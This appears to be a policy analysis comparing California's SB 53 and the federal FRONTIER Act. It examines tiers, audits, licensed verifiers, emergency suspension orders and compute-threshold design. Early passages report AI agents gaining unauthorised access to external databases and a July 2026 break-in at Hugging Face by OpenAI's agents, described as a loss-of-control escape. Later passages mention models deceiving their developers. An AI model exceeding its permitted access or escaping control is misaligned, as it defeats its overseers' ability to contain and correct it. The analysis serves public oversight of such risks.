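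SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little practice to judge. The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check the claims. The statute is much weaker on the checking. Officials receive documents and can go to court, but nothing in SB 53 gives them a right to test a model or send in an auditor. The report partly concedes this, saying that California will need a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make, and until the state does, frameworks like xAI's will pass.

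They add that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 would cover few such events. It counts theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly reports on incidents, which will be the first official account of what companies have disclosed.

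### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered education, the labour market and research. Obernolte and Trahan released that draft in June 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from it. The table sets out the tiers in the July text.

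| Tier | Trigger | Duties added at this tier | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each release; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework; registration with the Commerce Department; regular reports on risks from internal use | Yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses |
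| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate | Report at least every six months by a licensed verification organisation |

AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A company checks its tier on the first day of each month and has at least 90 days to comply after it first enters a higher one.

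Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion and earned $20 million falls in the lowest tier. Anthropic's proposed framework, which accepts either revenue or spending, would cover it fully. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may also be narrower than its drafters intended. SB 53 counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the U.S. House text describes only control "through an intermediary". On a literal reading, a parent company's revenue would not count towards the tier of an AI laboratory it owns directly. A court would probably correct this, but amending the bill would be easier.

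The federal and Californian thresholds sort companies differently. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $1.5 billion on AI is in SB 53's lighter tier and the FRONTIER Act's middle one. A manufacturer that earns $20 billion a year and has spent $400 million to train one large model is in SB 53's heavier tier and the FRONTIER Act's lowest. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have overridden SB 53, so the manufacturer would no longer have had to publish a framework, but the November revision would keep that requirement in place.

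In the lowest federal tier, the duty to evaluate is only nominal. The transparency report must include each catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework, along with the results. But only large developers must have a framework, so a developer in the lowest tier can truthfully leave those items blank.

That tier's duties are stronger than those of SB 53's equivalent. The federal definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is harmed, so a developer would probably have to report an escape like the one in July. The bill does not define "loss of control", however, and companies would surely argue about its meaning. Penalties also apply to every frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A start-up that published its transparency report 30 days late would face a penalty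 of up to $30 million, compared with no civil penalty under SB 53.

### Audits in the middle tier

A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability, so companies still choose their own. Unlike California's law, the bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which gives the government a way to reject a document like xAI's. It also requires a yearly audit of whether the company followed its framework.

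The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. In the example of the simulated network attack, an auditor with access to the test records should notice that the company sold the model to unvetted customers. But the auditor does not have to judge whether a 50 percent threshold made sense, and a company that carefully follows a weak framework would get a clean audit.

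Illinois's SB 315 requires a similar audit for large developers. Bullock notes that the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", but doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to define those terms. Developers pay their own auditors, so auditors have a reason to compete by causing developers the least trouble. Bullock blames this more on Illinois's limited regulatory capacity than on the law's drafting, and expected federal licensing to solve it.

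The FRONTIER Act's middle tier does not require auditors to have a licence, and its audit clause uses nearly the same words as the Illinois law. The bill forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one the next year.

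The June draft was stricter in this respect. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required every large developer to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report every six months on compliance and the adequacy of safeguards. The draft's definition of a large developer largely matched the state laws. Under the draft, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would probably have needed a licensed verifier, but under the July bill it needs only an ordinary audit.

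The July bill is stricter than the draft on developers with little revenue. The draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with no product would have had no duties, no matter what it trained. The draft also gave companies 15 days to report incidents, while the July bill and the Illinois and New York laws give them 72 hours. But the draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, and the July bill has no whistleblower section. That is a real loss because companies set their own thresholds, and insiders are most likely to know when a company has ignored one.

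### What the verifier has to judge

The top tier's assessment is harder than the audit because the verifier must assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

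Read literally, this is a permissive cost-benefit test. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $30 billion of benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If the verifier multiplies that cost by its probability, the model fails only when the chance of catastrophe is above 6 percent. The test allows more risk for more useful models. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could be stricter. But a verifier who set a stricter limit without such a rule would depart from the bill's definition.

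The verifier cannot estimate either side of the comparison without knowing what the model can do. Its licence application must therefore set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and explain how it will keep them up to date as new models appear. The developer must give the verifier unredacted materials and access to staff and systems. The assessments also cover internal use, so a developer cannot avoid them by not releasing its best model.

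If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first verifier with room for a client got its licence in September 2027, very large developers would have until September 2028 to hire a verifier. The first six-monthly report might not arrive until March 2029.

### What follows a bad assessment

The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any deficiencies and recommended corrective actions. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about them. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publish its own summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report.

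If the verifier's opinion is that the response is inadequate, the bill becomes unclear. Its penalties for very large developers cover failures of procedure, such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting something in the response. They do not mention a failure to reach acceptable mitigation or a refusal to carry out the recommended actions. (The list contains at least one slip. It includes the subsection on how state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, which no developer could violate, and omits the one on keeping records.)

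Section 6 of the bill, on cumulative obligations, helps a little. It does not mention assessments, but it gives very large developers all the duties of the tiers below, including the duty to comply with their own frameworks. A bad assessment can therefore lead to a fine if the facts in it also show a breach of a lower-tier duty. The consequences depend on what the verifier found:

| Finding | Legal consequence in the July text |
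|---|---|
| The developer broke its own framework | Up to $1 million a day |
| The framework falls short of the Under Secretary's minimum requirements | Probably up to $1 million a day |
| The developer follows an adequate-looking framework, but catastrophic risk still outweighs the benefits | Publication of the finding, and possibly extra assessments, but no clear penalty |
| The safeguards fail in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours and a possible order to suspend the model |

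The second row includes the word "probably" because of another gap. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office treats the minimum requirements as part of the duty to publish a framework, but the section that creates the duty and the fine does not mention them.

The third row matters most because the reason to hire a verifier is to find risks that the developer's own framework misses. Some of the text supports a stronger reading. One clause refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", which suggests that the drafters believed they had created such obligations. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that instruction is in a list of rules for licensing verifiers, so a developer could argue that it concerns corrective action by the verifier.

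Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft, under which a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's recommendations. He thought the agency might fix this by regulation but warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch their powers, so he preferred a clear enforcement clause in the statute. Trahan's office had signalled that it might be willing to add one. The July text has a detailed timetable for responding to recommendations but still lacks that clause.

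Customers and insurers would read a published finding of inadequate safeguards, and after a disaster it would be powerful evidence in a negligence suit. Those pressures would probably lead most companies to accept most recommendations. They would be weakest when the verifier has recommended a delay and the company believes a competitor is about to overtake it.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrective action that the developer did not take. This exception shows that the drafters foresaw developers ignoring the recommendations, which makes the missing penalty harder to explain.

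### Emergency orders

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order after a new finding. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

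The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read together, these definitions would allow an order against any model that presents a material risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. That threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, and a court might well decide that "imminent" requires more than a present material risk.

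The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. The clause responds to a recent use of export controls. According to Bullock, on 12 June 2026 the administration used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no firm view on whether the decision was wise, but objected that it relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have needed a written finding to issue a final order, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to justify the restriction.

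Unlike the assessments, emergency orders can apply to developers in every tier. But only licensed verifiers have a duty to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and only very large developers have to hire a verifier. For a company in the lowest tier, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from an incident report, a government test or the press.

### Tiering by developer, and its main weakness

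The sponsors defend the tiers as a way to concentrate on a few firms. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Franklin praises the bill for focusing only on a "handful of companies". Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan defend the idea more fully in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it instead of to particular models or uses. They reason in part that some dangers come from how a company works, such as how it protects its secrets and what it does with models before release, rather than from any one model. Ball, who also advised on *Trust but Verify*, has since joined OpenAI.

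The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, supports this part of the argument. Security, staffing and internal oversight also apply to the whole company, and a firm would otherwise have to document them again for each model. And a tier based on company size does not change whenever engineers find a cheaper way to train.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act adopt only half of this idea. A company comes under them by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. If a very large developer distils its best model into a small one using 4 × 10^24 operations, neither law requires the developer's framework to cover the small model. A rule that applied to the whole company could cover everything it builds. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this with its emergency orders, which also cover models later trained largely on a suspended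 model's outputs. But the orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people working with them, so they would not stop an independent firm that had copied the model's abilities.

The main objection to sorting by company size is that a small firm can build a dangerous model, and newcomers are the clearest case. A well-funded laboratory that rents 100,000 H100 chips at the autumn 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, and runs them at 35 percent of their rated speed, would pass 10^26 operations in about 33 days but need about five months to spend $1 billion on computing. It would then have another 90 days before it had to publish a framework, and it would not enter the middle tier until it had earned $50 million, which usually happens after a release. The laboratory's first frontier model would therefore reach the public with no federal duty to test it. SB 53 has a similar delay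 because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

This matters more if there are many such firms. A company that can pay $217 million or more for one successful run has usually also spent a lot on failed runs, experiments and salaries, so few developers above the compute threshold are likely to stay far below $1 billion for long. The money thresholds therefore delay the heavier duties more often than they remove them. The compute threshold leaves a larger gap, because a company that trains only models like DeepSeek's V4-Pro has no duties under either law, however much it earns.

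## Do compute and cost triggers avoid capability evaluation or postpone it?

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act sort developers by compute and money without testing a single model, and then require the larger developers to test what they build. An input trigger can replace evaluation in some parts of a law and not in others. There are five points where a law may have to judge what a model can do:

- entry, when the law first covers a model or developer
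- movement to a higher tier
- exemption or rebuttal, when a developer argues that a covered model is harmless
- the content of the duties, when somebody must act on what a model can do
- revision, when somebody changes the threshold

The table shows who judges capability at each point and what follows. "None" means that the law makes no such judgement there.

| Law or bill | Entry | Higher tier | Exemption or rebuttal | Content of duties | Revision |
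|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | None | None (one tier) | None | Developer, which must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | State agency, with a board's approval, resets the compute figures |
| SB 53 | None | None | None | Developer, using its own thresholds, and its framework sets the consequence | State department recommends, and the Legislature decides |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | None | Developer runs listed benchmarks and needs permits from 80 percent | Agency accepts a short form for narrow uses, and most duties fall away | Panel of judges grants, refuses or limits a permit | Agency changes the thresholds by rule |
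| FRONTIER Act, July text | None | None | None | Developer, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers, with suspension in an emergency | Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them |
| EU AI Act | None | Commission may designate a model below the threshold | Commission weighs the provider's arguments, and the upper-tier duties end or stay | Provider tests the model and reduces the risks it finds | Commission may amend the threshold |

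In every row of the table, compute or cost determines whether a model enters the regulated tier. Legislators tried to add capability judgements to this test through SB 1047's similar-capability clause and the distillation clause of New York's RAISE Act, but they removed both. They also removed SB 1047's exemption for models that their developers judged harmless. These deletions made the rules easier to apply but did not help identify which models are dangerous. An empty cell in the table means that nobody checks whether a model is dangerous.

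As the last two columns show, all five laws leave someone to judge a model's capability after it is covered, and keeping their thresholds sensible requires some evidence about models.

### Revising a threshold

As models grow and algorithms improve, a compute threshold can come to cover models it shouldn't and miss models it should. LawAI told California's working group on frontier models that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering what it was meant to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, agreed and advised policymakers to keep the ability to replace the metric itself as well as the number. The laws differ considerably in who may make these changes and on what evidence.

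SB 1047 gave the job to the Government Operations Agency, much as the Commerce Department could adjust the threshold in President Biden's executive order, according to Inside Global Tech. A nine-member board had to approve the agency's yearly compute figures. The text in AGORA reserves seats for an expert on weapons of mass destruction, one on AI safety and one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, alongside members from industry, academia and the open-source community. If the agency missed its deadline, the original 10^26 stayed in force. (LawAI wrote that the final bill had no updating apart from an inflation adjustment, which is right about the dollar figures and wrong about compute.)

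That board could have judged evidence of capability competently, but the bill would have given it evidence only about models above the threshold. The agency had to consider the compute used to train "covered models" that somebody had identified as likely to cause critical harm. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was not a covered model, so it would not have been counted however dangerous it was. The evidence could have supported raising the threshold, by showing that the dangerous models all took more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train, but it could not have supported lowering it, because it could not have revealed dangerous models below 10^26.

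SB 53 has a weaker procedure. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Only the Legislature can act on the report.

The California Department of Technology asked the public for input on the law's three definitions and accepted only submissions that arrived before 1 June 2026. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it told contributors to leave out confidential or proprietary information. That is normal for a public consultation, but most of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities is confidential. A company with unpublished test results on a mid-sized model could not submit them through the form.

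The department can still meet the law's requirements, because they are less demanding than those of SB 1047. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the definition of a frontier model should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. An official can identify the leading models by ranking them on ordinary benchmarks or by compute, without knowing whether any of them could help to build a weapon. This avoids dangerous-capability evaluation, but it doesn't show which models are dangerous. Developers of models behind the frontier are only "encouraged, but not required" to report safety incidents.

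The department must also align its definitions with federal law where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security later raised the federal threshold, the department would have a legal reason to recommend the same increase in California.

The Responsible Advanced AI Act would produce the most useful evidence of the five. Its agency would have a monthly benchmark score for every model trained with more than 10^24 operations, including many that never reach the permit tier, and could change the thresholds itself. But, as described earlier, the bill makes rules much easier to tighten than to loosen.

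### The FRONTIER Act's revision test

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and no others, and to publish the decision and its basis. The Under Secretary must weigh factors that include inflation, training costs, the efficiency of hardware and algorithms, and the effect on the companies concerned. Most of these factors are economic, and none of them shows which models present catastrophic risk.

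Suppose the Under Secretary considers raising the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations. The increase meets the statutory test only if models between the two figures do not present catastrophic risk. Judging that requires knowing what those models can do. Knowing how their developers protect them would also help, because the bill defines the risk by reference to a developer's storage, use and release of a model, and a capable model may present less risk if its developer handles it carefully.

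The bill produces more of this evidence about larger developers. Licensed verifiers report on very large developers, and large developers publish their own risk assessments. A developer in the lowest tier has no framework, so its transparency report may contain no assessment. Raising the threshold would probably relieve small developers, since the largest companies will have moved on to bigger models. The Under Secretary would therefore have the least evidence about the companies most likely to leave the law's scope, and would have to commission tests or guess.

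The bill's definition of catastrophic risk complicates the use of evidence for a lower threshold. It covers only risks arising from a "frontier model", which means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot present catastrophic risk, even if it can design a virus. An official would probably not read the definition so literally, and the problem has little practical effect in any case, because only Congress could lower the threshold.

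Congress would probably be slow to do so. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Raising the threshold would also be slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full two years allowed for review, a new threshold could not take effect before July 2029, because regulations need 180 days after publication. Epoch AI forecasts 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

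LawAI suggests writing the purpose of updates into the statute so that a regulator cannot extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots. One of its sample clauses would exclude models that the regulator "confidently believes pose little or no material risk", so a model would stay covered if the regulator was unsure of its risk. The FRONTIER Act's test looks similar, but it depends on whether a model presents catastrophic risk, and the text has no rule for cases where the Under Secretary cannot tell.

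### The postponement argument

The case that input triggers only postpone evaluation runs as follows:

1. Legislators want heavy duties because a few models could help cause very large harm.
2. Compute and cost do not reveal which of the models above a threshold could do so.
3. Heavy duties on every model above the threshold would therefore burden many harmless ones.
4. To avoid this, legislators keep the duties at the threshold light and reserve the heavy ones for models that prove dangerous.
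5. Somebody must evaluate a model to find out whether it is dangerous.
6. So a law with an input trigger and heavy duties needs capability evaluation as much as a law without one, only later.

Most people who defend compute thresholds, including LawAI and Heim and Koessler, accept that the thresholds postpone capability evaluation rather than replace it. Mainly critics treat compute as a substitute for evaluation and object that it is a bad one, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

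The evidence for the second step is good. Grok 4 had record compute without record ability, and a very large weather model has no relevant ability. The fourth step is a choice, because a legislator who thinks that the harm is bad enough, or that compliance is cheap enough, can put the heavy duties on every model above the threshold without evaluating its capabilities. The Assembly committee that removed SB 1047's exemption came close to this position. The argument therefore shows that a law needs capability evaluation if it tries to spare harmless large models, as most of these laws do.

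Any legislator who uses a threshold has to decide where to set it. Senator Wiener's defence of 10^26 operations rested on the view that existing models were not yet hazardous. That was a rough judgement about capability, and it did not require a new test of each model.

### What compute does without an evaluation

Compute and cost triggers reduce the number of models that need capability evaluation, even if they do not remove the need for it. By the estimate given earlier, a controlled study of whether a model helps novices with one hazardous task needs about 280 participants. Epoch AI expected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, so running one study on each would take about 8,400 people. That would be expensive but possible, while studying every model above 10^24 operations would be infeasible.

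The saving shrinks if nobody raises the threshold. With the 239 models projected for 2030, the same programme would need about 67,000 people. The saving also depends on having enough evaluators. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist, and concludes that the government has to do it at first. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start, though it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many there are and whether they can meet demand.

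Some duties need no evaluation. A company can register, name a contact, protect whistleblowers and report a theft of its weights without knowing whether its model is dangerous. These duties also cost the least, so little is lost if the model turns out to be harmless. Duties that scale with risk are harder to separate from evaluation. SB 1047 required cybersecurity "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including attacks by foreign intelligence services. A developer could not know how much security was appropriate without some idea of what a thief could do with the weights. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its safety protocol with those of companies that had built "comparably powerful models", and it would also need evidence to identify those models.

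Similarly, only some reporting duties require an estimate of how dangerous a model is. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the model can do. It must report a model that deceives its developer only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer would have 72 hours to estimate that risk.

Measures needed before training, such as a security plan or trained staff, can only be triggered by inputs such as compute or cost, because there is no model to test yet. The postponement argument does not apply to them, except that it raises the question of when they should end. If the finished model turns out to be harmless, continuing to secure it is wasteful, but only an evaluation can justify relaxing the security measures.

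Evaluation also recurs in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A verifier that learns of "emergent model capabilities" that undermine an earlier finding has seven days to send a new report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary can demand extra assessments at any time, and must revoke a verifier's licence if technical change has made its methods obsolete. Officials would not have to judge a model's capability to place its developer in a tier, but they would have to judge the methods verifiers use to evaluate that capability.

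### Designs that need no evaluation

A bill could avoid capability evaluation by capping training compute for everyone at, say, 10^27 operations, because applying the cap requires only counting operations. The cap would also limit distillation, because developers under it would have no stronger local model to copy.

A fixed compute cap weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a run of 10^27 operations in 2029 will produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^27 in 2026. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^26 by 2029. Setting the cap this way requires measuring the rate of progress, although comparing scores on ordinary benchmarks would probably be enough. Legislators could instead write a yearly halving into the statute and accept the error. If progress were twice as fast as the statute assumed, so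 that compute needs fell to a quarter each year, the best model allowed in 2029 would match a 2026 run of 8 × 10^27 operations even with the falling cap.

A cap also does more harm than any other design when it is wrong. If a harmless model would exceed the cap, its developer cannot comply by taking precautions, because building the model is banned. The public loses the model's benefits, and nobody will learn whether it would have been dangerous.

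The milder design applies one strict set of duties to every model above a threshold, without exemption. SB 1047's final text partly did this. It required security, a shutdown capability and a written protocol whatever the tests found, though the developer still had to run the tests before release. A version without any evaluation would drop the tests and might add insurance, a ban on publishing weights and limits on who may use the model. These rules would make sense for a dangerous model but would seriously burden the developer of a weather-forecasting model.

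### Counting the errors

A made-up example shows the tradeoffs of each design. Suppose developers train 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous. A compute threshold covers 45 of the dangerous models (90 percent) and 100 of the 950 harmless ones. An evaluation correctly flags 80 percent of the dangerous models tested and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| Rule for strict duties | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Models evaluated to assign duties |
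|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then evaluation | 36 of 50 (72%) | 10 | 145 |
| Compute alone | 45 of 50 (90%) | 100 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 49 of 50 (98%) | 185 | 855 |

An evaluation applied only to models above the compute threshold cannot add to the dangerous models the threshold catches, and it misses some of them. The threshold catches 90 percent of dangerous models and the evaluation finds 80 percent of those, so 72 percent end up covered. Dropping the evaluation would put 99 more models under strict duties, nine of them dangerous and 90 harmless. If the duties cost $10 million per model, covering each additional dangerous model would cost about $110 million. That would be worth paying if the duties cut the model's chance of causing a $1 billion disaster by more than 11 percentage points, or its chance of causing a $500 billion disaster by more than about 0.02 points. People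 who disagree about how bad the worst case is can therefore disagree about whether to keep the evaluation, even if they accept every other number.

The rule that accepts either condition looks safest, but it requires evaluating the 855 models that the compute trigger did not cover. Input triggers were meant to avoid this burden, most of which would fall on small developers.

The 98 percent also depends on the assumption that evaluators find four of the five dangerous models that compute misses, the same 80 percent that they find elsewhere. If they find only two, the total found is 47, and if they find none it is 45, no better than compute alone.

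There are good reasons to expect a lower rate. If a small model is dangerous, the most likely reason is that its developer trained it on one specialised subject, such as biological sequences, and such a model may be unable to process the standard tests. Small developers also have fewer people who know how to bring out a model's full ability. Compute thresholds and evaluations would then miss the same models for related reasons. Distilled models, however, are general-purpose, so the tests designed for their teacher models should work on them, and evaluators might find nearly all the dangerous ones.

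Two evaluations can also make the same errors. In the example, the first test misses nine of the 45 dangerous models above the threshold. A second test with unrelated errors would find about seven of them. A second test with similar questions, the same team and the same budget might find none, so hiring two evaluators is not much of a safeguard by itself.

### When an evaluation settles nothing

The example so far assumes every evaluation gives a clear result, but real evaluations often don't. Failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so harmless models are especially likely to get unclear results. Suppose that of the 45 dangerous models the compute trigger catches, the evaluation flags 36, wrongly clears two and gives unclear results for seven. Of the 100 harmless ones, it flags 10, clears 40 and gives unclear results for 50. The law then needs a default rule for the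 57 models with unclear results.

Now suppose the evaluators do worse work. They flag only 18 of the dangerous models and get unclear results on another 25, as well as on 70 of the harmless ones.

| Quality of the evaluation | Default when the result is unclear | Dangerous models under strict duties | Harmless models under strict duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Strict duties stay | 43 of 50 | 60 |
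| Better | Strict duties lapse | 36 of 50 | 10 |
| Worse | Strict duties stay | 43 of 50 | 80 |
| Worse | Strict duties lapse | 18 of 50 | 10 |

If strict duties stay by default, bad evaluation in this example does not reduce public protection, but it keeps 20 more harmless models under strict duties. If they lapse by default, bad evaluation halves the number of dangerous models under strict duties and makes no difference to developers of harmless models. This largely answers the postponement argument. With a strict default, the compute threshold protects the public on its own, and evaluation serves to release models from duties. With the opposite default, the threshold only determines which models are tested, and protection depends entirely on the quality of the test. The two wrongly cleared models escape strict duties in both cases, so a strict default does not help when an evaluation gives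 a clear but wrong result.

Among published positions, ARI's is the closest to a strict default. It wants every frontier model to pass a substantive evaluation before public release, with adequate safeguards for any dangerous ability. ARI does not spell out what happens when the evaluation is unclear, but a model whose abilities remain unknown would not have passed. SB 1047's April 2024 draft and the EU's AI Act also keep the duties in place unless the developer shows that they should not apply, although the SB 1047 draft let the developer decide whether it had shown this. A permit system has the same effect, since a company without a permit may not proceed.

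LawAI would let the default vary. It says legislators must decide whether a model is exempted by presumption or on evidence, whether the developer, a third party or a regulator makes that decision, and whether the exemption is permanent. For open-source models, LawAI suggests starting from an exemption and imposing restrictions only if the models are shown to materially increase a specific risk. Restrictions would therefore lapse by default for open-source developers, a position that rests on the view that current open models do more good than harm.

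LawAI also mentions exempting a model that has not contributed to a given risk after months of use. Relying on experience instead of testing is attractive because it needs no evaluators, but it works only for harms frequent enough to show up in that time. If a model has a 1 percent chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, it has a 99.5 percent chance of getting through its first six months without doing so, so a clean record is almost no evidence of safety.

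Orders under the FRONTIER Act's strongest power, by contrast, lapse by default. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model before making a full finding, but that provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order" and decide within 30 days. The order then ends seven days after that decision unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Final orders also lapse unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at the time.

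Forty-five days may be enough to evaluate a cyber risk, since the UK's AI Security Institute can test a model on its hardest network in hours. A controlled study of how much a model helps with a biological weapon takes months to organise, so it could not be completed in that time. The Secretary would have to act on older evidence or let the model return to use. "Adequate evidence" is not a high standard, and a court could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. So a cautious Secretary could probably keep a model suspended on an unclear but worrying result, though the text does not require it.

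One clause may discourage better evidence. It requires the finding to include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, and the assessment must apply those methods. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

The verifiers in the top tier have the opposite incentive. They can lose their licences over a failure they did not identify. The licence is most of what they have to lose, because they are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. A verifier therefore has reason to record an unclear result as a deficiency. But the July text has no clear penalty for a developer that disregards the recommended correction, so the doubt would appear in the published report and the model could stay on sale.

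The default also affects who pays to improve the tests. If strict duties stay, the developers of the 50 harmless models with unclear results have a direct financial reason to fund better evaluations. But they would prefer tests that clear models easily, so it matters who approves the tests. If strict duties lapse, no developer gains from a more accurate test, and the regulator has to pay for any improvements.
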